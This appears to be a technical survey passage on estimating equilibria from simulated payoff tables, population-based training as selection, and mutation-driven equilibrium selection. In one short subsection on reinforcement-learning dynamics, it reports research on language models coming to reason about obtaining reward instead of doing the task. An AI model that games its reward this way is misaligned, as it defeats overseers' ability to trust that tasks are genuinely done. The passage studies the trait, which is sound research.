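Small errors in estimated payoffs can change the number of exact equilibria, but approximate equilibria carry over between the true and estimated games. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* that if every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, every equilibrium of either game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the other.

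At a true equilibrium, no alternative strategy has a higher payoff than the current one. The estimated payoff may be up to ε too low for the current strategy and up to ε too high for the alternative, so the apparent gain from switching is at most 2ε. The same bound holds for mixed strategies, because their payoffs are weighted averages of table entries, and an average of errors cannot exceed the largest error.

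An analyst who lists every 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated table will therefore include all the true equilibria. The list may also contain other combinations of strategies, but in the true game no player could gain more than 4ε by being the only one to deviate from any of them.

*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee to other quantities that change by at most a fixed multiple of the payoff error, such as the players' average payoff in a given outcome. The number of equilibria does not qualify, because it can jump when a payoff changes by an arbitrarily small amount.

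A pure equilibrium survives payoff errors of at most ε if every player would lose more than 2ε by switching. In the stag hunt, the A equilibrium survives any errors below 0.5, and the B equilibrium survives any below 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, errors just above 0.5 can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the estimated table.

### How many matches does this take?

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded samples is likely to stray from its true value. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the table has K of them, all the estimates are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ when each pairing plays

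m = ln(2K/δ)/(2ε²)

matches. With 50 policies for each of two players, there are 2,500 pairings and K = 5,000 payoffs. For ε = 0.02 and 95% confidence, m is about 15,000 per pairing, or 38 million matches in total. Halving ε quadruples the total. Using 500 policies for each player raises m only to 21,000, but the number of pairings grows a hundredfold, and the total passes five billion. Symmetry helps, because 50 policies that can play on either side form only 1,275 distinct pairings.

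Areyan Viqueira and colleagues reduce the number of matches needed by sampling in rounds. After each round, their algorithm drops outcomes that cannot be pure equilibria because some player clearly gains by switching. For mixed equilibria, it can only drop strategies that do clearly worse than an alternative whatever the other players do, so it saves fewer matches. In their experiments, this approach often matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with far less data.

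An alternative to Hoeffding's inequality is a bound based on Rademacher averages, which multiplies the match results by random plus and minus signs and measures how far the resulting averages are from zero. This bound covers the whole table at once and doesn't depend explicitly on the number of payoffs, which helps most when the payoffs rise and fall together from match to match. But its constants are larger, so at 90% confidence it can be tighter than Hoeffding's inequality only for tables with more than 50 million payoffs.

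For smaller tables, a better way to save matches is to use the variance of the results. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a policy wins half its matches. If it wins 98% of them, the results vary much less. When that variance is known, Bernstein's inequality, which takes variance into account, requires about 1,600 matches for the same guarantee instead of 15,000. Cousins and colleagues develop bounds that use variances estimated from the data, and they stop sampling a pairing once its payoffs are accurate enough. The savings depend heavily on how the variances differ across the table.

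Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, aim to recover the exact results of α-Rank, which ranks policies according to which changes of strategy raise a player's payoff. If any two payoffs that a player compares differ by at least Δ, then 2 ln(2K/δ)/Δ² matches per pairing are enough to get the direction of every comparison right with probability 1 − δ. The list of pure equilibria is then also exact, because it depends only on those directions.

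This condition becomes harder to meet as the table grows. With 50 policies, the formula requires at least 59,000 matches per pairing, because 50 payoffs between 0 and 1 cannot all be more than 1/49 apart. If the payoffs were independent and uniformly distributed, the smallest gap in the whole table would typically be about four millionths, and the formula would require over a trillion matches per pairing.

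Rowland and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive method. It keeps a confidence interval for each payoff, samples only the pairings involved in unsettled comparisons, and settles a comparison when the two intervals no longer overlap. No adaptive method is guaranteed to stop if two of the payoffs are exactly equal. They also show how to calculate the range of rankings that remain possible if sampling stops early. In a soccer example with ten agents, uncertainty about payoffs made the ranking uncertain, which matters if a trainer uses the ranking to decide which agents to train further.

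### How many approximate equilibria are there?

A list of approximate equilibria is useful only if it is reasonably short. Mixed ones usually can't be counted, because slightly changing the probabilities gives infinitely many more, but pure ones can. In a two-player game with N strategies each and independent payoffs uniform between 0 and 1, a given payoff is the best reply or within ε of it with probability close to 1/N + ε. The mean number of pure ε-equilibria is therefore about

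N² × (1/N + ε)² = (1 + Nε)².

With 50 policies and payoff errors of up to 0.02, the analyst has to list all the 0.04-equilibria to be sure of including the true equilibria. On average, nine of these are pure, compared with one exact pure equilibrium. Even 38 million matches would then leave several candidates for each true equilibrium.

The number of pure ε-equilibria also grows with the number of players. *Pure ε-equilibrium in random games* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2025) proves that for any fixed ε above zero, the probability that a random game has a pure ε-equilibrium approaches 1 as players are added. For exact pure equilibria, the limit is about 63%. A game with n players has on average n outcomes in which all players but one choose their best reply and the remaining player chooses the second best. In each of these outcomes, the remaining player has some fixed chance of gaining less than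 ε by switching, so with enough players at least one of the outcomes is almost certainly a pure ε-equilibrium.

If n players each have two actions and payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, the mean number of pure ε-equilibria is (1 + 2ε − ε²)^n. For ε = 0.04, the mean is about 2 with ten players and about 1,900 with a hundred.

Opposed interests limit this growth. Pradelski and Tarbush model zero-sum games by drawing independent payoffs from a range of width 1, then subtracting the average across players from each payoff in an outcome. With many players and enough actions each, a pure ε-equilibrium almost never exists when ε is below 1/2 and almost always exists when it is above. A tolerance suited to measurement error is much smaller than 1/2, so it rarely creates pure equilibria in such games.

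Averaging over too few matches can produce extra equilibria because the estimates tie. Suppose each match pays each player 0 or 1, and the true averages are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. After ten matches per pairing, each estimate has eleven equally likely values. A 50-by-50 table of these estimates has about 21 pure equilibria on average, most of them involving ties, while a table of the true averages has one on average. The average falls to 1.6 after 100 matches per pairing and is almost exactly one after 15,000. Pradelski and Tarbush find a similar effect in games with many players. Ties have little effect if the number of possible payoff values grows faster than the number of players, but if it grows more slowly, the number of pure equilibria increases without limit.

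### Error can hide shared or opposed interests

Sampling error can also make the players' interests look less related than they are. Suppose two teammates always receive the same payoff, so the true correlation κ is 1, but an analyst estimates each player's payoffs from separate matches. Let s² be the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true payoffs across the table. The errors are independent, so they increase the variance of each player's estimated payoffs without adding to the covariance. The measured correlation is therefore 1/(1 + s²).

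If payoffs and errors are both normal, Berg and Weigt's scaling law, under which the number of pure equilibria grows like N^(2κ/(1+κ)), then gives

N^(2/(2+s²))

for the estimated table, compared with N for the true one.

The effect can be large when policies are about equally good. If the true win rates in a table have a standard deviation of five percentage points around 50%, an average over 100 matches has an error of the same size, so s² = 1 and the measured correlation is 0.5. Using ten times as many policies would then multiply the number of pure equilibria by 10 in the true table, but by only 4.6 in the estimated one. With 10,000 matches per pairing, the measured correlation would be 0.99.

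In a zero-sum game, the same mistake raises the measured correlation from −1 to −1/(1 + s²). The true game has a single equilibrium, but at any correlation above −1 the mean number of equilibria grows exponentially with N, so the estimated table can gain mixed equilibria that the true game doesn't have.

An extreme case is a zero-sum table made from 50 copies of one policy. All the true payoffs are equal, so every combination of strategies is an equilibrium. If each player's payoffs were estimated from separate matches, the result would in effect be a random game in which the players' payoffs are unrelated to each other. Such a game has about 320,000 equilibria on average, a number that here would reflect only sampling error. Saved policies from neighbouring stages of training may resemble this case, because they often play almost identically.

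The analyst can avoid the problem by scoring both players from the same matches. The errors in the two payoffs are then opposite in a zero-sum game and identical in a team game, so the measured correlation stays at −1 or +1. In other games, the errors have a correlation ρ, equal to the correlation between the two players' results in repeated matches of the same pairing. The measured correlation becomes (κ + ρs²)/(1 + s²), which differs from κ unless ρ equals κ. The analyst can estimate ρ and s² from repeated matches and then solve for κ.

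## Is population-based training a process of selection and mutation?

Population-based training copies successful policies, which makes it a form of selection. Its random changes are less like mutation, because they alter how a policy learns rather than what it does. Most new behaviour comes from the training each member does between copies. Results about which strategies spread therefore apply to population-based training better than counts of rest points under mutation do. Counts for random payoff tables also need correcting, because those of trained policies have considerable structure.

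### The 2017 algorithm

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method as a way to tune hyperparameters, which are the settings of a learning algorithm, such as its learning rate. The members of the population are neural networks that train at the same time, each with its own weights and hyperparameters. Every member repeats the same cycle:

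1. It trains by gradient descent for a while (between one and ten million steps in the reinforcement-learning experiments).
2. It compares its recent score with the scores of other members.
3. If it is doing badly, it discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a better member.
4. It changes the copied hyperparameters at random, typically multiplying each by 1.2 or 0.8, and goes back to training.

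Jaderberg and colleagues tried several rules for the third step. Under truncation selection, a member in the bottom fifth copies a random member of the top fifth. Under t-test selection, a member picks another at random and copies it only if the other's last ten scores are significantly higher. Members go through the cycle without waiting for each other.

A toy problem shows why copying weights helps. Two workers try to maximise 1.2 − θ₀² − θ₁², starting from θ₀ = θ₁ = 0.9, but one can shrink only θ₀ and the other only θ₁. Left alone, each ends with a score of about 0.4. If the weaker worker copies the better one every four steps and then slightly perturbs its direction of search, the pair reaches the maximum, mostly because of the copying.

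On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game environments, the best agent's average score rose from 93% of human performance with 40 runs that never copied each other to 106% with a population of 40. On four Atari games, the score rose from 147% to 181%. Populations of ten or fewer gave poorer and more variable results, and adding members helped less above 20 to 40. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) later adapted the method to any kind of model by splitting training into short trials, each of which can start from an earlier trial's weights.

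### Leagues, best replies and language models

In the 2017 reinforcement-learning experiments, each member had its own environment, so its score didn't depend on what the others did. In DeepMind's Capture the Flag experiments, published in 2019, scores did depend on the other agents, because thirty agents played matches in teams of two, with and against each other. A matchmaking rule favoured opponents of similar strength. Each agent learned from an internal reward with its own weights on events such as picking up a flag, but match results determined which agents were copied. The perturbation step changed these internal rewards as well as the learning settings.

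DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in the same year, in a league. The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and nine "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. DeepMind regularly froze copies of the learners and kept them as opponents, and the main agents played more often against the copies that still beat them than against the others. Because the league keeps these copies, a strategy cannot die out as it can in the replicator dynamics.

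In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a more formal version of the same idea. PSRO applies the double oracle method described earlier to an empirical game, using a reinforcement-learning run to find each new best reply. If the game is finite and the payoffs and replies are exact, the process stops at a Nash equilibrium of the full game. PSRO trains each new policy against the current mixture rather than randomly varying an old policy, so theories of random mutation mostly don't apply to it.

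Self-play has since spread to language models. In SPIRAL (2025), one model learns by playing both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a negotiation game. It has a single set of weights, so there is no population to select from. One reason to avoid populations is the amount of compute they need. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run that used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, and twenty such runs in parallel would need 210,000.

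Reflection AI trained two specialists separately, one for reasoning and tool use and one for conversation and safety, but combined them by distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. For some kinds of task, each specialist is equally likely to be the teacher for a given response.

Distilling two teachers into one student is not selection either. The student minimises the average of its divergences from the two teachers, so its ideal probability for each token is proportional to the square root of the product of theirs. Suppose one teacher gives a token a probability of 99%, the other gives it 20%, and only one other token is possible. An ideal student gives the first token 83%. Copying one teacher would give 99% or 20%, and a population with equal numbers of both teachers would average 60%.

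### Copying as selection

The table sets the steps of population-based training beside their nearest counterparts in the replicator-mutator equation.

| Step in training | Nearest counterpart | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a better member | Selection | Depends on rank or a test, not on the size of the payoff |
| Perturbing hyperparameters | Mutation | Changes how a member learns, not its strategy |
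| Gradient steps between copies | None | Move every member, in a consistent direction |
| Scores from play within the population | Payoffs that depend on the mix | Match, if members do play each other |
| 20 to 80 members | Infinite population | Chance alone can eliminate a strategy |

The first row is the closest fit. If all members go through truncation selection at once, each member of the top fifth leaves two descendants on average (itself and one copy), each member of the bottom fifth leaves none, and everyone else leaves one. Each strategy's share of the population is then multiplied by the average number of descendants its players leave. This is the discrete-time replicator dynamics with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0.

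Truncation selection uses only the rank of each score, so adding a constant to every score or doubling them all changes nothing. The replicator-mutator equation lacks this property, as the stag hunt with 10 added to each payoff showed. But truncation selection also ignores the size of an advantage. In the replicator equation, as *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics* writes it, the logarithm of a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff advantage. Under truncation selection, a rare strategy at the top of the ranking doubles its share every round, however small its lead.

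In a population of 40, the best strategy, if only one member had it, would on average spread to 2 members, then 4, then 8, and then to eight more each round, reaching the whole population after seven rounds in total.

T-test selection is closer to the original equation. With two strategies, A and B, and a share x of A, the average change in x is proportional to x(1 − x)(p − q), where p is the chance that an A player passes the test against a B player and q is the chance that a B player passes it against an A player. The difference p − q normally has the same sign as A's payoff advantage, in which case the rest points and their stability are the same as under the replicator dynamics, and only the speed differs.

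The agreement can fail when many members copy at once. In the game where two agents each receive 1 for picking different tasks, suppose 19 of 40 members pick the first task and 21 the second. The first group earns slightly more, so eight members of the second group copy it, which makes the split 27 to 13. Now the second group earns more, so eight members switch back, and the population alternates between the two states forever. If members copy one at a time, as in Jaderberg and colleagues' version, the population stays close to an even split.

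### What the scores measure

Whether members play each other can matter more than the copying rule. Suppose 40 members each play a pure strategy, A or B, in the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2. If they play each other, A players earn more than B players only when there are at least 28 of them. Starting from 28 A players, truncation selection fills the population with them in two rounds, but starting from 27, it removes them all in four. If each member instead plays a copy of itself, an A player always scores 4 and a B player 2, so a single A player is enough for A to take over.

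In the second case, gradient steps can work against copying. A member that plays A with probability x against its own copy scores 3x² − x + 2. Above x = 1/6, this score rises with x, so copying favours members that play A more often. But a member below x = 2/3 earns more from B than from A, so its own gradient steps reduce x.

The outcome depends on how varied the population is at the start. If the 40 starting values of x are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance that none is above two thirds is less than one in ten million. Some member will almost certainly learn to play A, and the others will copy it. If every network starts with x close to one half, none is above two thirds, so they all learn to play B and there is no better member to copy.

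### Perturbation is not mutation of strategies

Duong and Han mention an interpretation of the mutation probability q from the study of language, in which offspring learn a grammar from a teacher. At q = 0 they always learn the teacher's grammar, and at the highest q they are equally likely to learn any grammar. Under this interpretation, population-based training has q = 0, since a copy starts with the same weights as the original. It therefore has no counterpart to the extra interior rest points that appear when q rises above zero.

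Perturbation can still affect behaviour through later learning. One of the hyperparameters in the DeepMind Lab experiments was the entropy cost, which acts like the exploration temperature T. In the stag hunt, a single policy in self-play can keep to the A outcome only below T = 0.32. A member that starts at T = 0.25 can still do so after one 20% increase, to 0.30, but not after a second, to 0.36. So a perturbation can change which rest points exist for a member, whereas mutation would change the member's strategy directly.

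The perturbations are also biased slightly downward. Multiplying a setting by 1.2 and then by 0.8 leaves it at 0.96 of its original value. Without selection, the learning rate in a line of descent would typically fall to about two thirds of its starting value after 20 perturbations. This could account for a little of the learning-rate decay that Jaderberg and colleagues observed, but not all of it. Learning rates also fell in their image-generating networks, where the factors were 2 and 0.5, which have no such bias.

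Population-based training also selects settings by their immediate results. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that this greedy process can hurt performance later in training and produce worse networks than a good hand-tuned schedule would. In a game, settings that reduce exploration tend to raise scores immediately by reducing mistakes. The population may therefore stop exploring early and keep whichever outcome it has reached.

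*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models selection among training recipes in a finite population. One of its results about the models that the winning recipes produce assumes that a single trait of the recipe determines the relevant behaviour, and that increasing that trait never reduces the behaviour. Population-based training gives little reason to expect this, since the best learning rate changes during training.

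### Learning between copies

The Price equation, a general formula from evolutionary biology, separates copying from everything else. As *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) states it, the change in the average value of a trait z is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + ⟨wΔz⟩,

where w is a member's number of descendants relative to the average, and Δz is the change in the trait between parent and descendant. The covariance is the effect of selection, and the second term, an average over the population, is the effect of transmission.

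Suppose the probability of cooperating averages 0.6 in the top fifth of a population, 0.4 in the bottom fifth and 0.5 in between. One round of truncation selection raises the population average by 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04. If the next period of training raises every member's probability by 0.1, that increase belongs to the transmission term and is more than twice the effect of selection. In the replicator-mutator equation, transmission consists only of random switching. The DeepMind Lab results suggest that transmission can be much larger in training, since the agents reached 93% of human performance without any copying.

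Gradient steps are also a kind of selection, but among the actions of one policy, as with the Q-learning rule described earlier. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) draws the same parallel for other standard learning rules. Population-based training therefore has two levels of selection, one among actions within each member and one among members. The Price equation covers both levels by splitting the covariance into a part between groups and an average part within them. In the stag hunt with self-play, the two parts had opposite signs for members with x between 1/6 and 2/3.

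*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives a population-level equation from the learning of individual agents. The equation is close to a replicator equation over a continuous range of policies, but two differences matter for the equilibrium counts. A policy's fitness can depend on the learning process as well as the game, and mutation is additive rather than weighted by payoff. If a mutation model suits training at all, this favours the additive version, whose rest points approach Nash equilibria as mutation weakens.

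### Small populations

In a population of 40, members can come to share an ancestor by chance alone. Suppose all members are equally good and noise decides who ranks in the top and bottom fifths. In each round of truncation selection, about 1.5% of pairs acquire a common parent. After 47 rounds, two randomly chosen members have about a 50% chance of descending from the same original network, and after 100 rounds the chance is 77%.

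Two equally good strategies therefore rarely coexist for long, unless each does better when it is rare. The t-test rule slows the loss of one of them, because the test seldom finds a large enough difference between equally good members for one to copy the other. Gradient steps can also bring back a lost behaviour, which copying cannot do. The theory's stable rest points are still a guide to where a small population spends its time, but the population may leave one by chance.

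### How traits spread in a single model

Researchers have begun to apply the idea of selection to the training of a single language model. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

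The simplest version of such an account is a selection equation. Let x_i be the probability of response i, r_i its reward, and z_i equal to 1 if the response has the trait and 0 otherwise. If training follows the replicator dynamics, the trait's frequency changes at the rate

dz̄/dt = Σ z_i x_i(r_i − r̄) = Cov(z, r).

This is the selection term of the Price equation. A trait spreads if responses that have it receive more reward than average, even if the trait did not cause the reward.

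Actual training departs from this form in at least three ways. First, a plain policy-gradient step on softmax preferences multiplies each response's advantage by its probability, so rare responses get a much weaker push than under the replicator dynamics.

Second, many methods compare a response only with others to the same prompt. Suppose that 80% of responses to an easy prompt have a trait and 20% of responses to a hard one do, and that every response earns 0.9 on the easy prompt and 0.1 on the hard one. Across both prompts the trait has a covariance of 0.12 with reward, but within each prompt the covariance is zero, so such a method does not select for or against the trait. Reflection AI used this property to deal with a possible bias in its automated judge towards whichever of two answers came first. The company fixed the order for each prompt, so the bias cancelled within each group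 of responses.

Third, all responses share the same weights, so a change on one prompt can spread to others. Reflection AI trained its conversational specialist partly on tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Nothing had selected for these questions there, so their spread belongs to the transmission term. Penalties for unnecessary questions reduced the problem.

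*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one trait of particular concern, reasoning about how to get reward instead of doing the task. More varied training makes this reasoning more likely to dominate, and enough variety can compensate for a low starting probability. The logarithmic form of the replicator equation in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) suggests why. A response's log-probability adds up its advantages over time, so a habit that is rewarded in every environment gains at every update, not only when one particular environment comes up.

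### Do trained payoff tables look random?

Czarnecki and colleagues tested their spinning-top picture on games that included tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, small boards of Go and Hex, and StarCraft II. For the board games, they generated policies with search programs of different strengths and random seeds. They added versions that tried to lose, to cover the lowest skill levels. For StarCraft II, they used 888 agents from the AlphaStar league.

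They then solved each table, removed the policies in the solution, and repeated this with the remaining policies, which sorted them all into layers of decreasing skill. The layers were typically largest at intermediate or low skill and small near the top, and policies in the middle also belonged to more three-way cycles. A table of policies saved late in training may therefore show much less cycling than one from the middle of the same run.

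Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a way to separate skill from cycles in 2019. In a symmetric zero-sum table A, let s_i be policy i's average payoff against all the policies. Then

A_ij = (s_i − s_j) + C_ij.

The first part is transitive, meaning it ranks the policies in a single order. The second part, C, is cyclic, and each of its rows averages zero.

A small cyclic part can still determine the equilibrium. Suppose three policies beat each other in a cycle by a margin c, and the first also has a skill advantage d over the other two. If d is greater than c, the first policy beats both others and is the only equilibrium. If d is half of c, the equilibrium puts probability 1/2 on the policy that beats the first, 1/3 on the first, and 1/6 on the remaining one, so the most skilful policy is not the most used.

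For larger tables, suppose skill rises in equal steps from one policy to the next, and the cyclic part adds an independent, normally distributed term to each pairing. If each step equals one standard deviation of that term, some policy beats all the others in about 95% of tables, even with 56 policies. This almost never happens in a random table of that size. If the steps are a tenth as large, the probability falls to about 2%. Saving policies ten times as often could make the steps much smaller, but neighbouring policies would then also have similar cyclic parts, so the probability would be higher than 2%.

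None of this changes the number of equilibria, because a two-player zero-sum payoff table without ties almost always has exactly one. Skill changes which policies are part of that equilibrium. The measured tables are weaker evidence about games with partly shared interests, where the number of equilibria is uncertain.

### Near-duplicates and low rank

Near-duplicate policies affect the number of equilibria in those games, and population-based training produces them by design. Suppose a table has 50 policies for each player, made up of five distinct styles with ten nearly identical copies of each. Suppose also that payoffs between styles are independent, and that the payoffs of copies of a style differ by tiny independent amounts.

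The mean number of pure equilibria is still one. But wherever a pair of styles forms a pure equilibrium, the tiny differences between copies create a random ten-by-ten game, which has nine equilibria on average. These equilibria are the same behaviour for practical purposes. Using the figure for 50 independent policies here would treat copies of the same style as independent policies. It makes sense to merge policies whose payoffs are the same to within sampling error before counting.

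Tables can also have low rank, so a few numbers per policy are enough to reproduce all the payoffs. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel found some evidence of this in 2023 by using two numbers per policy to predict match results in measured tables. Their predictions were better than those from Elo ratings, which use one number per policy.

Low rank limits how many strategies an equilibrium needs. Suppose the column player's mix affects the row player's choice only through r numbers. If the mix uses more than r + 1 strategies, the column player can shift probability among them without changing those numbers. The row player's incentives stay the same, so the result is another equilibrium, and the original belongs to a continuous family. An isolated equilibrium therefore uses at most r + 1 strategies per player, so for fixed r, the number of isolated equilibria grows at most polynomially with the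 number of strategies. In random games, the number grows exponentially because of equilibria that use about a third of all strategies.

If a symmetric zero-sum table has a skill ranking and a single cyclic component (two numbers per policy), some equilibrium uses at most three policies, however many the table contains. In a random table with 56 policies, an equilibrium would use about 28.

In a random symmetric zero-sum game, a new strategy has an even chance of beating the current equilibrium mix. PSRO instead adds a policy because it beats that mix, so after every successful addition the old mix is no longer an equilibrium, as in the rock-paper-scissors example of double oracle.

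## Which equilibrium does exploration select?

When a game has several equilibria, exploration can move learners from one to another. If mutation is rare but never stops, a finite population ends up spending nearly all its time at one particular equilibrium, wherever it starts. In the stag hunt this is all-B, the stable outcome with the lower payoff. But the population can take far longer than any training run to get there, and which equilibrium it favors depends on how mutation rates vary between states. Gradually lowering the exploration temperature also leads to all-B, and much sooner.

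### Counting mutations

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) and a paper by Peyton Young from the same year study finite populations with continuing mutation. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) describes a simple version in which every agent plays every other agent in each round, using the best reply to what the others did in the previous round. With a small probability ε, an agent mutates and does the opposite.

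Without mutation, a population playing the stag hunt reaches all-A or all-B and stays there. With mutation, it can get from any state to any other, so the long-run share of time it spends in each state doesn't depend on where it started. Economists call a state stochastically stable if this share stays above zero as ε shrinks towards zero.

Suppose there are 20 agents, and each prefers A only if at least 13 of the other 19 play it. Seven simultaneous mutations can then move the population from all-A to all-B, while the reverse takes 14. In a large population, the first move requires one third of the agents to mutate and the reverse requires two thirds.

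When ε is small, the chance of leaving all-A in a given round is proportional to ε^7, and the chance of leaving all-B is proportional to ε^14. Cutting ε to a tenth makes the first event ten million times rarer and the second a hundred trillion times rarer. As ε shrinks, the share of time the population spends at all-B therefore approaches 100%.

By the same argument, exploration selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in any symmetric two-strategy coordination game, however much better the other equilibrium is. If both payoffs against an A player rose by 100, to 104 for A and 103 for B, the payoff at all-A would be 52 times the payoff at all-B. But switching between the equilibria would take the same numbers of mutations as before, so the population would still end up at all-B.

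With more than two equilibria, a population can pass through one on the way to another, so the calculation has to compare the most likely routes between every pair of equilibria.

### How long selection takes

The table gives the average number of rounds before a population leaves all-A.

| Mutation probability ε | 20 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 420 | 260,000 |
| 5% | 29,000 | 6.5 billion |
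| 1% | 1.4 billion | 1.4 × 10^21 |

The wait grows exponentially with population size. It is longest when mutation is rare, which is also when the theory's prediction is sharpest. At ε = 5%, 20 agents that start at all-A have about a 3% chance of leaving within 1,000 rounds, so in a run of that length the starting point matters much more than stochastic stability.

Both the wait and the equilibrium selected can change if agents learn differently. *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (Van Damme and Weibull, 2000) mentions a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo that selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In that model, agents meet in random pairs and copy the strategy with the higher average payoff. Starting from all-B, two A mutants are enough to move the population to all-A if they meet each other, because A then averages 4 and B averages 2. Leaving all-A takes at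 least five mutants out of 20.

With 20 agents and ε = 1%, a population that copies this way leaves all-B after about 1,000 rounds. Population-based training also copies agents that did well in their matches, so in this respect it is closer to Robson and Vega-Redondo's model than to one in which every agent best-replies to the whole population.

### Mutation rates that depend on the state

Bergin and Lipman object to the assumption that the mutation rate is the same in every state. If mutation represents experimentation, agents at all-A have little reason to experiment, since they already receive the highest payoff in the game. Agents at all-B might experiment in the hope of finding a higher payoff.

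Suppose the mutation rate is ε near all-B and ε^a near all-A. With 20 agents, the chance of leaving all-A is proportional to ε^(7a), compared with ε^14 for all-B. If a is greater than 2, all-A is harder to leave, and the population ends up there as ε shrinks. In Bergin and Lipman's example, about 40% of the population must mutate to leave the better equilibrium and 60% to leave the worse one, so the selected equilibrium switches at a = 3/2.

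They prove more generally that, for any long-run pattern of behaviour possible without mutation, some choice of mutation rates makes the population's long-run behaviour approach that pattern as the rates all shrink to zero. Such patterns include staying at a strict equilibrium (one where every player would lose by switching), splitting time between two equilibria in a given proportion, and following a cycle. Rare mutation therefore narrows down the possible outcomes only if one restricts how its rate varies between states.

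The rates must shrink at different speeds for this to work. If the rate at all-A is always a hundredth of the rate at all-B, the population still ends up at all-B as both rates approach zero. But real exploration rates stay above zero. With 20 agents and rates of 10% at all-B and 0.1% at all-A, the population spends only about a three-millionth of its time at all-B. At the same ratio, all-B would become the more common state only if the rate at all-B fell below about 1.1%. At that threshold, the population would stay in either state for about 7 × 10^22 rounds at a time.

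### Why mistakes may favour the risk-dominant equilibrium

Van Damme and Weibull reply that people make mistakes less often when those mistakes reduce their payoff more. In the stag hunt, a mistake reduces an agent's payoff by 1 at all-A (from 4 to 3) and by 2 at all-B (from 2 to 0). Agents should therefore make fewer mistakes at all-B, which already takes more mutations to leave.

In their model, agents can lapse less often by taking more care, but care has a cost, and eliminating lapses would be infinitely costly. For one cost function they use, the chance of a lapse is δ/(δ + l), where δ is the weight on the cost of care and l is the average loss from a lapse. If an agent who lapses picks A or B at random, l is 1/2 at all-A and 1 at all-B. With δ = 0.01, agents lapse about 2% of the time at all-A and about 1% at all-B.

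As δ shrinks, the ratio of these rates approaches two, so both rates shrink at the same speed and the original result holds. Van Damme and Weibull prove this more generally for cost functions that meet certain conditions. They also give an example that violates the conditions. In that example, the stochastically stable equilibrium need not be unique, but the risk-dominant one is still among the possible outcomes.

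Kolstad argues in *Evolution with endogenous mutations* that the important assumption is that agents respond to payoff losses, not that avoiding mistakes takes effort. This matters in the stag hunt because agents who experiment less when their payoff is high will do so at all-A, where they get 4 instead of 2, while agents who experiment less when a mistake would lose them more payoff will do so at all-B.

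Softmax choice depends on differences between payoffs, so it belongs with the second group. Suppose N agents revise their actions one at a time. Each switch away from A involves a smaller payoff loss than the one before, because A's advantage, 3x − 2, shrinks as the share x of A players falls. These losses add up to N/6 between all-A and the threshold at x = 2/3. The corresponding total from all-B is 2N/3, four times as much. At low temperatures T, the waiting time to leave therefore grows roughly like e^(N/(6T)) for all-A and e^(2N/(3T)) for all-B. The mutation rates shrink at different speeds, as Bergin and Lipman's argument requires, but the difference favours all-B.

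In another reply, *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi prove that when agents interact only with their neighbours, a large enough population selects the risk-dominant equilibrium whatever the pattern of mutation rates. Suppose agents on a ring each play their two neighbours, and B is the risk-dominant action. An agent with one B neighbour does better with B, so two adjacent agents who switch to B can convert the whole ring, however long it is. Leaving all-B takes more mutations as the ring grows, which eventually outweighs any given difference in mutation rates.

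### When exploration differs between agents or over time

In a training run, some agents may explore more than others. If only six of the 20 agents in the earlier example ever mutate, the population can never leave all-A or all-B, so the starting point determines the outcome. If seven to 12 of them mutate, the population can leave all-A but not all-B, so it eventually reaches all-B and stays there.

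Trainers also tend to reduce exploration over time. Robles (1998), in *Evolution with Changing Mutation Rates*, finds that the population still ends at the equilibrium that a small constant mutation rate would select, provided the starting point stops mattering in the long run. The conditions for this become stricter as the population grows. Pak (2008), in *Stochastic stability and time-dependent mutations*, shows that the long-run distribution converges if the mutation rate falls slowly enough and its total variation is finite.

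For 20 agents at all-A, the exploration rate falls slowly enough if it falls no faster than t^(−1/7), where t is the number of rounds. If it falls faster, the chances of seven simultaneous mutations add up to a finite total over all future rounds, and the population may never leave. A rate of t^(−1/7) is still 14% after a million rounds. For 50 agents, the limit is t^(−1/17), which is still 44% after a million rounds. A rate of t^(−1/3), which drops to 1% over the same period, falls too fast for either population.

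Exploration may also fall faster in states the learners have visited often. Bergin and Lipman cite a result by Blume that this can again lead to many long-run outcomes, because the states a population happens to visit early become harder to leave.

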